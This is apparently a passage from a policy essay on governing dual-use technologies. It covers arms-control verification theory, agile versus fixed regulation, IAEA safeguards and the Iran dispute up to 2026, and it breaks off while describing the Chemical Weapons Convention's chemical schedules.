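# Agile regulation, fixed rules and the institutions that keep widely available technology peaceful

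## Why widely available technology is hard to govern

Governing a widely available technology means keeping it peaceful when many states, firms or individuals could use it to do serious harm. The usual tools are laws, licences, inspections, treaties and the exchange of information. Nuclear energy, industrial chemistry, synthetic DNA and AI all raise this problem to some degree, because they have spread widely and have both peaceful and harmful uses.

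Diffusion is the spread of a technology to many holders who can each use it independently. A government that alone owns a dangerous machine can guard it. When two hundred governments or several thousand laboratories each own one, they all depend on one another's care and honesty. Dual use means that a technology has both peaceful and harmful uses, often with the same equipment or knowledge. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Banning the harmful use therefore endangers the peaceful one, and a weapons plant can pass for a peaceful plant.

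Nearly every technology has dual uses to some extent, so calling a technology dual-use explains little. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) instead distinguish technologies by how easily an outsider can tell the military form from the civilian one, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. If the two forms look alike, inspectors need to get closer. If the technology is widely used, close inspection is dangerous for the inspected state, because inspectors looking for armed drones also learn how the country builds its other drones. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies with which modern states have armed themselves, and the attempts to limit them.

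| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military form easy to recognise | Long-range rockets since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspection |
| Military form hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Their claim is about the effect of technology, all else equal, and they accept that whether states reach a deal also depends on politics. Their cases are weapons that states might limit by treaty. Hobbyists with laboratory equipment are not parties to treaties, so the spread of technology to individuals adds a difficulty that the data do not measure.

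### When secret cheating pays

A small calculation shows why so much depends on inspection, even between rivals who would both prefer restraint. Suppose each gets 3 if both refrain from arming and 1 if both arm. A rival who arms secretly while the other holds back gets 5, but falls to 1 if the other finds out, because the other then arms too. Let p be the chance of detection. Cheating is worth, on average,

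5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p

and honest restraint is worth 3. Cheating pays as long as 5 − 4p is more than 3, which means as long as p is below one half. Once the chance of detection exceeds one half, even a purely selfish rival does better by keeping the promise.

This is attractive because it doesn't require trust. But it assumes that both rivals know the numbers, care only about the average result and decide once, and that the honest one always responds to a violation. It also assumes that detection comes early enough to wipe out the cheat's whole advantage. The chance of detection has to exceed two thirds if a cheat still gets 2 after detection, or three quarters if undetected arming yields 9 instead of 5.

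Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals cannot always inspect until p is high enough, because inspections can expose military secrets. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how best to attack it. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspected side becomes easier to defeat, and sometimes no level of inspection does both. In the example of the two rivals, suppose inspection lowers each side's payoff by c because it exposes secrets, whether or not that side cheats. Restraint is then worth 3 − c, so if c is greater than 2, both are better off in an open arms race, however good the inspectors are.

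In each round of Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that arms secretly pays for the attempt, may fail, and may get caught. The other side can offer a reward for compliance, but can withdraw it only after learning of a violation. A deal survives if the reward, multiplied by the chance of discovery, exceeds what the state expects to gain by cheating. They trace the trade-off through Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the findings to overthrow it, and that the obstruction then made Iraq look guilty.

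Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and the record gives them some support. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty of that year did not cover underground tests. The required value of p is therefore partly negotiated, and opponents of a deal can always ask for a higher one. Daley expects the same dispute over agreements on AI, along with a further problem: better data analysis helps a monitor catch violations but also infer secrets from the same records, so a stronger monitor may leave less room for agreement.

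### When everyone is fairly careful

Disaster does not require a rivalry, or even bad faith. Give every holder of a technology a 1% chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance that n independent holders all avoid one is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The risk is about 10% with 10 holders, passes 50% at 69 and reaches 87% at 200. For 200 holders to pose the same risk as 10, each would have to become about twenty times safer.

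The arithmetic assumes that everyone carries the same risk, that nobody learns from anyone else's near miss, and that the risks are independent. Independence matters most, because if all 200 relied on the same faulty safety system, they would tend to fail together. The chance of at least one disaster would then be lower, as low as 1% if they always failed together, but in that case all 200 would have a disaster at once. Real holders also differ greatly in how much risk they carry, so a regulator may achieve more by finding the few most careless than by improving the average.

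In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people who would deliberately cause mass destruction would only slightly reduce the risk that some easy means of doing so devastates civilization, perhaps by 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether such a technology would need one malicious user or many thousands. If one is enough, halving a large number of them barely reduces the risk.

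### Restriction, surveillance and defence

In his paper, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point produce capabilities this dangerous, making the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably stop states from harming one another, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would choose destruction whatever the consequences for themselves. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than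 half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The mildest response is to restrict access. Governments can run background checks on laboratory staff, and a few closely watched companies can sell synthetic DNA as a service so that fewer people own the machines that make it. This works best when some ingredient is scarce, and it fails when the ingredients are common household items. It also slows research and gives more power to whoever controls the supply. Secrecy works little better. A scientist who asks colleagues to stop publishing will persuade few of them without giving a reason, but explaining the danger spreads knowledge of it.

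Bostrom therefore considers surveillance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that watching the whole world would cost about $140 a person per year, less than 1% of world output. A state might have only days or hours to act once a threat became clear, so it would need the capacity for such a system beforehand. Some dangers would also call for strong global governance, because one state's refusal to cooperate could leave everybody exposed.

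The scheme carries large risks. Bostrom lists despots who become impossible to remove, the loss of refuge for unpopular beliefs, and a world government that one bad ideology could capture permanently. He gives no overall verdict, but argues that the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger the case for these powers.

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, cites the surveillance tag as the extreme of a tendency he rejects. He argues that central authority is often itself the source of the risk, and points to Covid, when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge airborne spread, and compulsory distancing and vaccination provoked a political backlash. His alternative, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", is to speed up technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more power. He imagines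 a pandemic in 2042 that fizzles out because buildings filter their air and 60% of people wear a mask or stay at home when their pocket testers detect the virus.

Bostrom also wants protective technology to come first, but he and Buterin disagree about what to do where defence is much harder than attack, as it may be with nuclear weapons. Bostrom argues that speeding up protection offers no lasting solution in such cases. The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that the defences will not be ready if very powerful AI is only a few years away. He answers with legal liability, including liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks. If that proved too weak, he would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that stops it from running without fresh signatures every week from three international bodies. This would make it possible to cut the world's available computing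 power by 90–99% for a year or two. Although Buterin opposes central control, he ends up wanting a form of it for emergencies, albeit one that is all-or-nothing and spares consumer devices.

The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, has tried to make these ideas more concrete with two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, both running to 2035. One follows Buterin's programme. In the other, "Tool AI", people get most of the benefits of advanced AI from controllable systems that have little ability to act on their own. The institute offers the scenarios for criticism rather than as predictions. They therefore help to show what a defensive path would require, but are not evidence that it would succeed.

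### Why law arrives late

All of these answers need rules, and rules take time to make. The pacing problem is the gap between fast-changing technology and the slower-changing law that governs it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) describes gridlocked legislatures and very slow courts while technology accelerates. This leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. The European Union, for example, was still drafting its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers had to rewrite the act before passing it.

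Faster lawmaking would not fully solve this, for a reason that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out in 1980. While a technology is young, society can still steer it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow", a phrase quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design of the motor car, but could not have foreseen the smog it would cause. A UN scientific panel has since described a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI.

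The dilemma is a tendency with many historical exceptions, which *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, sorts into three groups. In the first, the technology is new but causes harm in a familiar way. A new kind of factory, for example, still emits known pollutants that regulators know how to limit. In the second, which includes civil aviation and nuclear power, a small number of competent operators can build layers of precaution into their equipment and routines. In the third, the danger comes from the research itself, before the technology is on sale. The hard cases are technologies that cause harm in unfamiliar ways, those whose harm depends on how people respond, and those that are broad, loosely defined capabilities. AI arguably fits all three descriptions.

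Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct. A system of many small units is easier to redirect than one that depends on a few huge ones. This advice is harder to apply when technology spreads widely, because many small units also have many independent holders.

### Fixed rules and agile regulation

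A fixed rule is one that lawmakers can change only by repeating the full procedure that made it, such as passing a new statute or ratifying a treaty amendment. Critics call such rules rigid. Agile, or adaptive, regulation is regulation that its makers intend to revise often and quickly, through trials, guidance, scheduled reviews or delegated powers (a legislature's permission for an executive body to change specified parts of a law).

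The best case for agility starts from ignorance. Wiener, in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), lists four features that emerging technologies often have:

1. Regulators know little about them at first.
2. They keep changing.
3. They may bring extreme harms or benefits that are unlikely but enormous.
4. People react to the rules, for instance by evading them or by turning against them.

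Wiener concludes that regulation should be adaptive by default, with planned reviews that let regulators learn and adjust. Ignorance and constant change directly support that conclusion. Extreme risks support it less well, because nobody can learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that leaves no chance to try again. For these risks, Wiener recommends working through scenarios in advance. The remedy for evasion and backlash is to plan for coping with harm as well as preventing it.

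Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser make the same case in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), using the example of early steam trains. The authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, but neglected exploding boilers. They argue that legislatures don't have to choose between acting too early and acting too late, because they get more than one attempt. Buterin's recent example of a rule fitted too closely to the technology of its time is SB-1047, a Californian bill that would have applied to AI models that cost over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model for about $6 million.

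Frequent revision of rules conflicts with legal certainty, which means being able to know in advance what the law requires. A company designing a factory or a model has to plan years ahead, and a citizen can hardly obey a rule that changed last week. Frequent revision also favours those who can afford to take part every time. Economists call the result capture, in which the regulated industry comes to shape the rules for its own benefit. Dickinson (2026) explains in *Law Proofing the Future* that capture happens because a handful of large technology companies each have much to gain from a favourable rule, while the cost is spread so thinly over the public that few people bother to fight it.

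Dickinson only partly supports the case for fixed rules, though. He wants less technology-specific legislation of any kind, and would leave most disputes to old general principles, such as liability for harm, which judges extend case by case. He also describes ossification, in which the procedure for changing a rule becomes so burdensome that agencies stop using it and issue informal guidance instead. Making a rule too hard to change may therefore lead to changes that are quicker, less visible and less accountable than any open revision. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024), which favours agility, contrasts its approach with "rigid one-and-done provisions" but concedes that adaptive governance carries risks too.

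The strongest argument for fixed rules, and I think the one most relevant to the spread of technology, is the value of a commitment that nobody can quietly change.

Two rivals hold back only while each expects the other to stay bound. If either can redefine a violation, shorten the list of inspected sites or soften the penalty by administrative notice, the other can't tell whether cheating is worthwhile, and arming becomes the prudent choice. A slow amendment procedure gives every party time to notice a change and respond. The case for agile regulation is strongest where regulators are still learning what the danger is, and the case for fixed rules is strongest where the rules are promises between parties who distrust each other. Both conditions apply to a widely available technology that is changing fast.

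### Consent, and five questions

No inspector can watch everyone, so most compliance is voluntary and depends on legitimacy, which means that people accept a rule as rightly made. People may accept a rule because those it affects had a say in it, because the procedure was fair and open, or because the results are good. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy.

Acting quickly makes the first two harder to secure. An agency that skips consultation saves months but can then justify its rule only by good results, which may be enough while they last. Bostrom allows that, as far as his hypothesis goes, a single dominant superpower could impose the necessary controls on everyone else. Their legitimacy would then rest on results alone. Buterin's account of the Covid mandates illustrates the weakness of relying on results, since people who had no part in a decision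 have little reason to support it once they doubt that it works. Consultation can also fail, by taking so long that the rule no longer fits the technology.

Any arrangement for a diffused technology has to settle five questions:

1. How do the rules change? The answer includes who can start a change, how long it takes, and whether it binds those who voted against it.
2. Who checks compliance? A checker needs staff, expertise, money and legal access, as well as independence from those it checks.
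3. What do the parties disclose, and to whom? An inspector, a rival and the public may each need different information.
4. Who can object? Governments, firms and ordinary citizens may have a vote, a right to consultation, a route to court, or nothing.
5. What happens to violators? Detection deters only if something follows from it, soon enough to take away the gain.

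## Nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna check their civilian nuclear work. In return, they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament. The IAEA has become the usual model for proposals to create a similar agency for AI.

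### From the Baruch Plan to the treaty

The first American proposal was far more ambitious. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the United Nations' new atomic energy commission, called for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, beginning with the uranium mines. The officials and scientists behind the idea had concluded that inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to guess what a country intended to do with the product of a lawful enrichment plant. If only the authority could run such plants, finding a national one would be enough to prove a violation.

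The plan failed over timing and punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. Baruch also insisted that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Moscow, which could expect to lose most votes at the UN and was building a bomb of its own, refused. The commission endorsed the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

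In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States share nuclear technology, since other countries were learning it anyway, and ask for inspection in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to both promote nuclear energy and inspect its use. But India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

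The NPT entered into force in 1970. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member must put all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, the IAEA's term for its checks. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty has never been amended. An amendment needs approval from a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's board, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

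### Counting uranium and plutonium

Safeguards work much like a financial audit, with kilograms in place of money.

1. The state declares its nuclear facilities, hands over their designs, and reports how much nuclear material each one holds and every later change.
2. Operators weigh and analyse the material. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements on items they choose themselves, and send samples to the agency's laboratories.
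3. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras, so that they need not measure everything again on each visit. The IAEA verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.
4. Inspectors return to compare the accounts with what is there.

At the end of each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Because no measurement is perfect, the result is rarely zero, and the agency needs a standard for how much missing material matters and how soon it must notice. A tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives the aim as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed to make one bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). Inspectors aim to detect a loss within one month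 if the material is ready for use in a weapon, within three months if it is still in spent fuel, and within a year if it is natural or low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That stock contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235 (0.6 × 440.9), or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, likewise said the stock was enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors should normally check such material every month.

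Accountancy works best where the material comes in countable pieces, like the fuel assemblies of a power reactor. It works less well at large plants that handle powders and liquids. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept one false alarm in twenty, they have to ignore any shortfall below 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. An operator who removed 8 kg would set off the alarm only about 6% of the time. In the earlier example of two rivals, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection passed one half. Here, the chance of detection reaches one half only when the operator removes about 132 kg, more than sixteen significant quantities. At such plants inspectors therefore calculate balances more often and rely heavily on cameras, seals and instruments that track the flow of material.

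### What the agency can vouch for

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. How much it could conclude about a state depended on the rights the state had granted it. The treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. The Additional Protocol, a later and optional agreement, lets inspectors look for undeclared material.

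| Legal basis in 2024 | States | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
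| Outdated exemption for states with little material | 15 | Nothing |
| Voluntary agreements of the five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material at selected facilities remained in peaceful use, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| Agreements on particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Those items remained in peaceful use |

The agency could thus rule out hidden nuclear work in fewer than half of the states. The figures changed little the next year. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) again lists 75 states with the strongest conclusion, and 63 still under evaluation. Ukraine cannot join the 75 as long as inspectors cannot verify some of the material it declared before the war.

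The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, several hundred of whom work on safeguards. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and more than a third of that goes to safeguards. Member states often pay late. AllMind AI, a news service that summarises documents by machine, put overdue contributions at roughly €135 million in late 2025, about a third of a year's budget, and mentioned a risk to the payroll. The IAEA had identified €4.4 million in savings in its plans for 2026 and 2027. Governments that want stricter inspections don't always fund them, and a member can weaken the inspectorate by paying late.

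### Adapting a treaty that nobody amends

Iraq exposed the largest gap in the original system. It was an NPT member, and inspectors who visited its declared nuclear material before 1991 found that material in place. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War that year, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council discovered a secret enrichment programme, part of it in undeclared buildings at a site the IAEA had visited regularly. Iraq had never declared the material in this programme, so its nuclear accounts had still balanced.

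The IAEA quickly closed part of the gap. Code 3.1 of the technical arrangements attached to each safeguards agreement sets when a state must report a new plant. The old version normally required the report 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the building could be almost finished. In 1992 the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors asked states to submit the design as soon as they decide to build, and governments accepted the change one by one.

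The Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997, took longer because it creates new duties. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its manufacture of enrichment equipment, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium and plutonium.

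Each state may decline an additional protocol. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) records that by 30 June 2025, 144 states had one in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. Brazil has refused to take on further duties while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals, and Egypt objects that neighbouring Israel remains outside the treaty. The states that decline are not a random sample, because a government with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. However, refusing is lawful and does not prove that a state is hiding anything.

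A much smaller reform was similarly slow. In 1974 the IAEA introduced the small quantities protocol for states with little or no nuclear material. Its original text suspended a state's duty to report its initial stock and the IAEA's right to inspect. This saved those states paperwork, but the IAEA could not confirm that they had so little material. The IAEA's board called the text a weakness in 2005 and replaced it, but each state had to agree to the new version in an exchange of letters, and 15 states still had the old one in 2024.

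The IAEA had no power to impose the change, so it stopped drawing any conclusion about these states. For a government, this means little more than a gap in an annual report, but the number of states with the old exemption fell to 13 by mid-2025. Saudi Arabia, which plans to build nuclear power stations, was among those that gave it up. The remaining states probably pose little danger individually, but it is discouraging that an uncontroversial correction to a fixed system is still incomplete after twenty years.

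The IAEA moves faster when it changes only how it uses its existing powers. For each state, analysts now list the ways it could obtain material for a bomb and estimate whether each would take under two years, two to five years, or longer. The agency checks the shorter routes and sensitive materials more often and more thoroughly. It finalised a more consistent version of this procedure in 2024 and had applied it to 45 states by the middle of 2025. It consulted governments, including 25 members of its board, but needed no ratification because the procedure does not change the legal rights of states or inspectors. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of the 45 states.

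Standard safeguards agreements let a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than explosives, such as powering submarines. No state has yet used this exception. Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines and is negotiating the terms with the agency (Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, 2026). The drafters of the 1970s left the details to later negotiation, and the first agreement is likely to set the precedent for other states.

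### Iran since June 2025

Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily for two periods, the second of which ended in February 2021. That same month, it stopped applying the new Code 3.1, although the agency regards that rule as binding. From then on, inspectors had no access to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so they lost track of how many it had.

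The inspectors still knew a great deal about the uranium itself. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that they had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance, mainly for failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared places. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that day. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

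In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections. By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to Grossi's statement to the board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand full compliance. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, in Arms Control Today, links the vote to Iran's cancellation of the Cairo agreement that day. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency halted all its verification in the country. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station for three days in June and again in September, but not to the bombed sites.

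Inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera records that lets them trust an old figure. Once that chain breaks, the figure of 440.9 kg is reliable only for June 2025. If inspectors return, they will have to find the uranium and measure it again, and any shortfall could mean that Iran moved some of it or that the bombing buried or scattered it. The agency's guidelines call for a check every month, but by November 2026 there had been none for seventeen months.

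Satellite pictures are a poor substitute for inspections. In early 2026 the IAEA saw vehicles regularly coming and going at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but satellite pictures don't show what a vehicle is carrying. Inspectors have never seen Iran's new enrichment plant, and the agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. In a confidential document, the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

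Iran argues that inspection is impossible under the threat of attack. It cites the US president's public threats against its nuclear facilities, as Associated Press recounts, and an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. An inspector who established where the uranium is would settle whether it had been diverted, but anyone who obtained that information could use it to target an attack. Safeguards data are confidential, but the agency must report its main findings to a board that includes the United States.

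The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that the danger is a pretext. In a joint statement quoted in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), they say that no "current technical reason" prevents access and that inspectors have long been ready to return. The visits to Bushehr partly support them by showing that Iran can arrange an inspection when it wants one. But Bushehr is a power station whose fuel comes from Russia, and its location is publicly known. Both Iran's fear and the suspicion that it is hiding something are more plausible for the missing uranium. The agency's legal position is that a state cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances.

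### Who punishes a violator

The IAEA cannot impose serious penalties. Its board can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote and must then report it to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto, which Baruch had wanted to avoid. The board found Iran in non-compliance in 2025, after questions about its undeclared material had been open for more than six years, but postponed the report to the Security Council to give Iran more time, as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) explains. When the four Western powers introduced another resolution a year later, they were still offering Iran a chance to change course before the board reported it.

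That resolution passed on 10 June 2026 with 21 votes in favour, 3 against and 10 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger opposed it, according to Internazionale's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026), and Iran accused the board of "whitewashing military aggression". Britain, France and Germany had restored older UN sanctions in September 2025 through a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but Russia and China refused to recognise the step.

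The simple calculation about cheating assumed that the honest side always responds to a violation. In Iran the inspectors detected plenty of violations, but the lawful response was slow and contested. Two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, responded quickly by attacking Iran. IAEA member states have previously resolved that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating and ended the inspections that could have shown what was left. It is still impossible to judge whether the attack delayed an Iranian bomb or made one more likely, partly because nobody outside Iran can say where the uranium is.

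### The review conference of 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The eleventh review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without a final document, the third in a row to do so. In 2015 the United States rejected the text over a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia rejected it over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which Russia occupies in Ukraine.

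This time the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had already cut the text from 13 pages to eight. He saw no consensus and never put the text to the members. The United States then proposed adopting only the paragraphs on improving future reviews, but Russia and China opposed separating them from the rest, so the conference did not adopt those either.

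The practical damage is limited, because review conferences do not change the treaty and every legal duty under it continues. The members' discontent is clearer from what the drafters removed or weakened in pursuit of agreement. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists these changes, which affected criticism of larger and more modern arsenals, a call for a successor to New START (the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which expired in 2026), and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments.

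### An unequal treaty that has mostly held

The complaint of unequal treatment is accurate. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. The five choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection, while other members must open all of theirs. The five also have a duty to disarm, but the treaty sets no deadline and provides no inspectors to verify it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, built weapons, and accept inspections only of particular items. The number of nuclear weapons worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, but mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow that have now lapsed.

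Even so, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory when they joined. The treaty recognises five of today's nine as nuclear-weapon states, and of the other four, only North Korea was ever a member.

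The treaty is only one reason that so few countries have nuclear weapons. Many never wanted them, and others relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned secret programmes in the 1970s and 1980s largely because the United States threatened to withdraw its support. States that meant to build a bomb also had good reason not to join, so the members' record overstates the treaty's effect. Still, inspections give neighbours a way to show each other that they are not building weapons. Brazil and Argentina both had enrichment programmes and long suspected each other, and without inspections each would have had more reason to arm in case the other did.

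The treaty has therefore kept working despite its inequality, but that inequality has made it hard to improve. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned after the 2026 conference that if the nuclear-weapon states neglect their own promises, they cannot assume others will keep theirs. The other states can lawfully act on their discontent by declining the Additional Protocol or leaving the treaty. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of Iran's parliament were discussing withdrawal in November 2026. North Korea, the only country to have announced its withdrawal and gone through with it, did so in 2003 and tested its first bomb less than four years later.

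## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspections of industry

Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention promises never to make, keep or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it owns. The treaty makes no exception like the NPT's for five nuclear-weapon states. Governments signed it in 1993, it entered into force in 1997, and 193 states have joined. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 500 staff in The Hague, checks compliance. Members declared stockpiles totalling more than 72,000 tonnes and were originally due to destroy them by 2007. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

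The OPCW's permanent job is to monitor the chemical industry, where civilian factories, most of them privately owned, handle the ingredients of poison gas every day. Chemical plants make thousands of different products and often switch between them, so inspectors cannot simply track quantities of two metals, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium and plutonium.

### A broad ban and detailed lists

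Under the general purpose criterion of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A chemical is toxic if its action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

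Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, chlorine is lawful when used to disinfect a city's water but is a chemical weapon when dropped from a helicopter in a cylinder. If a chemist invents a new poison next year, the treaty already forbids its use as a weapon.

Intentions are hard to inspect, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that governments must declare and inspectors may check. The lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A fourth category covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

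| Category | Example | A site must be declared above | Routine inspections apply above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use | 100 g a year for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
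| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War now used to make plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many solvents, drugs and pesticides | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

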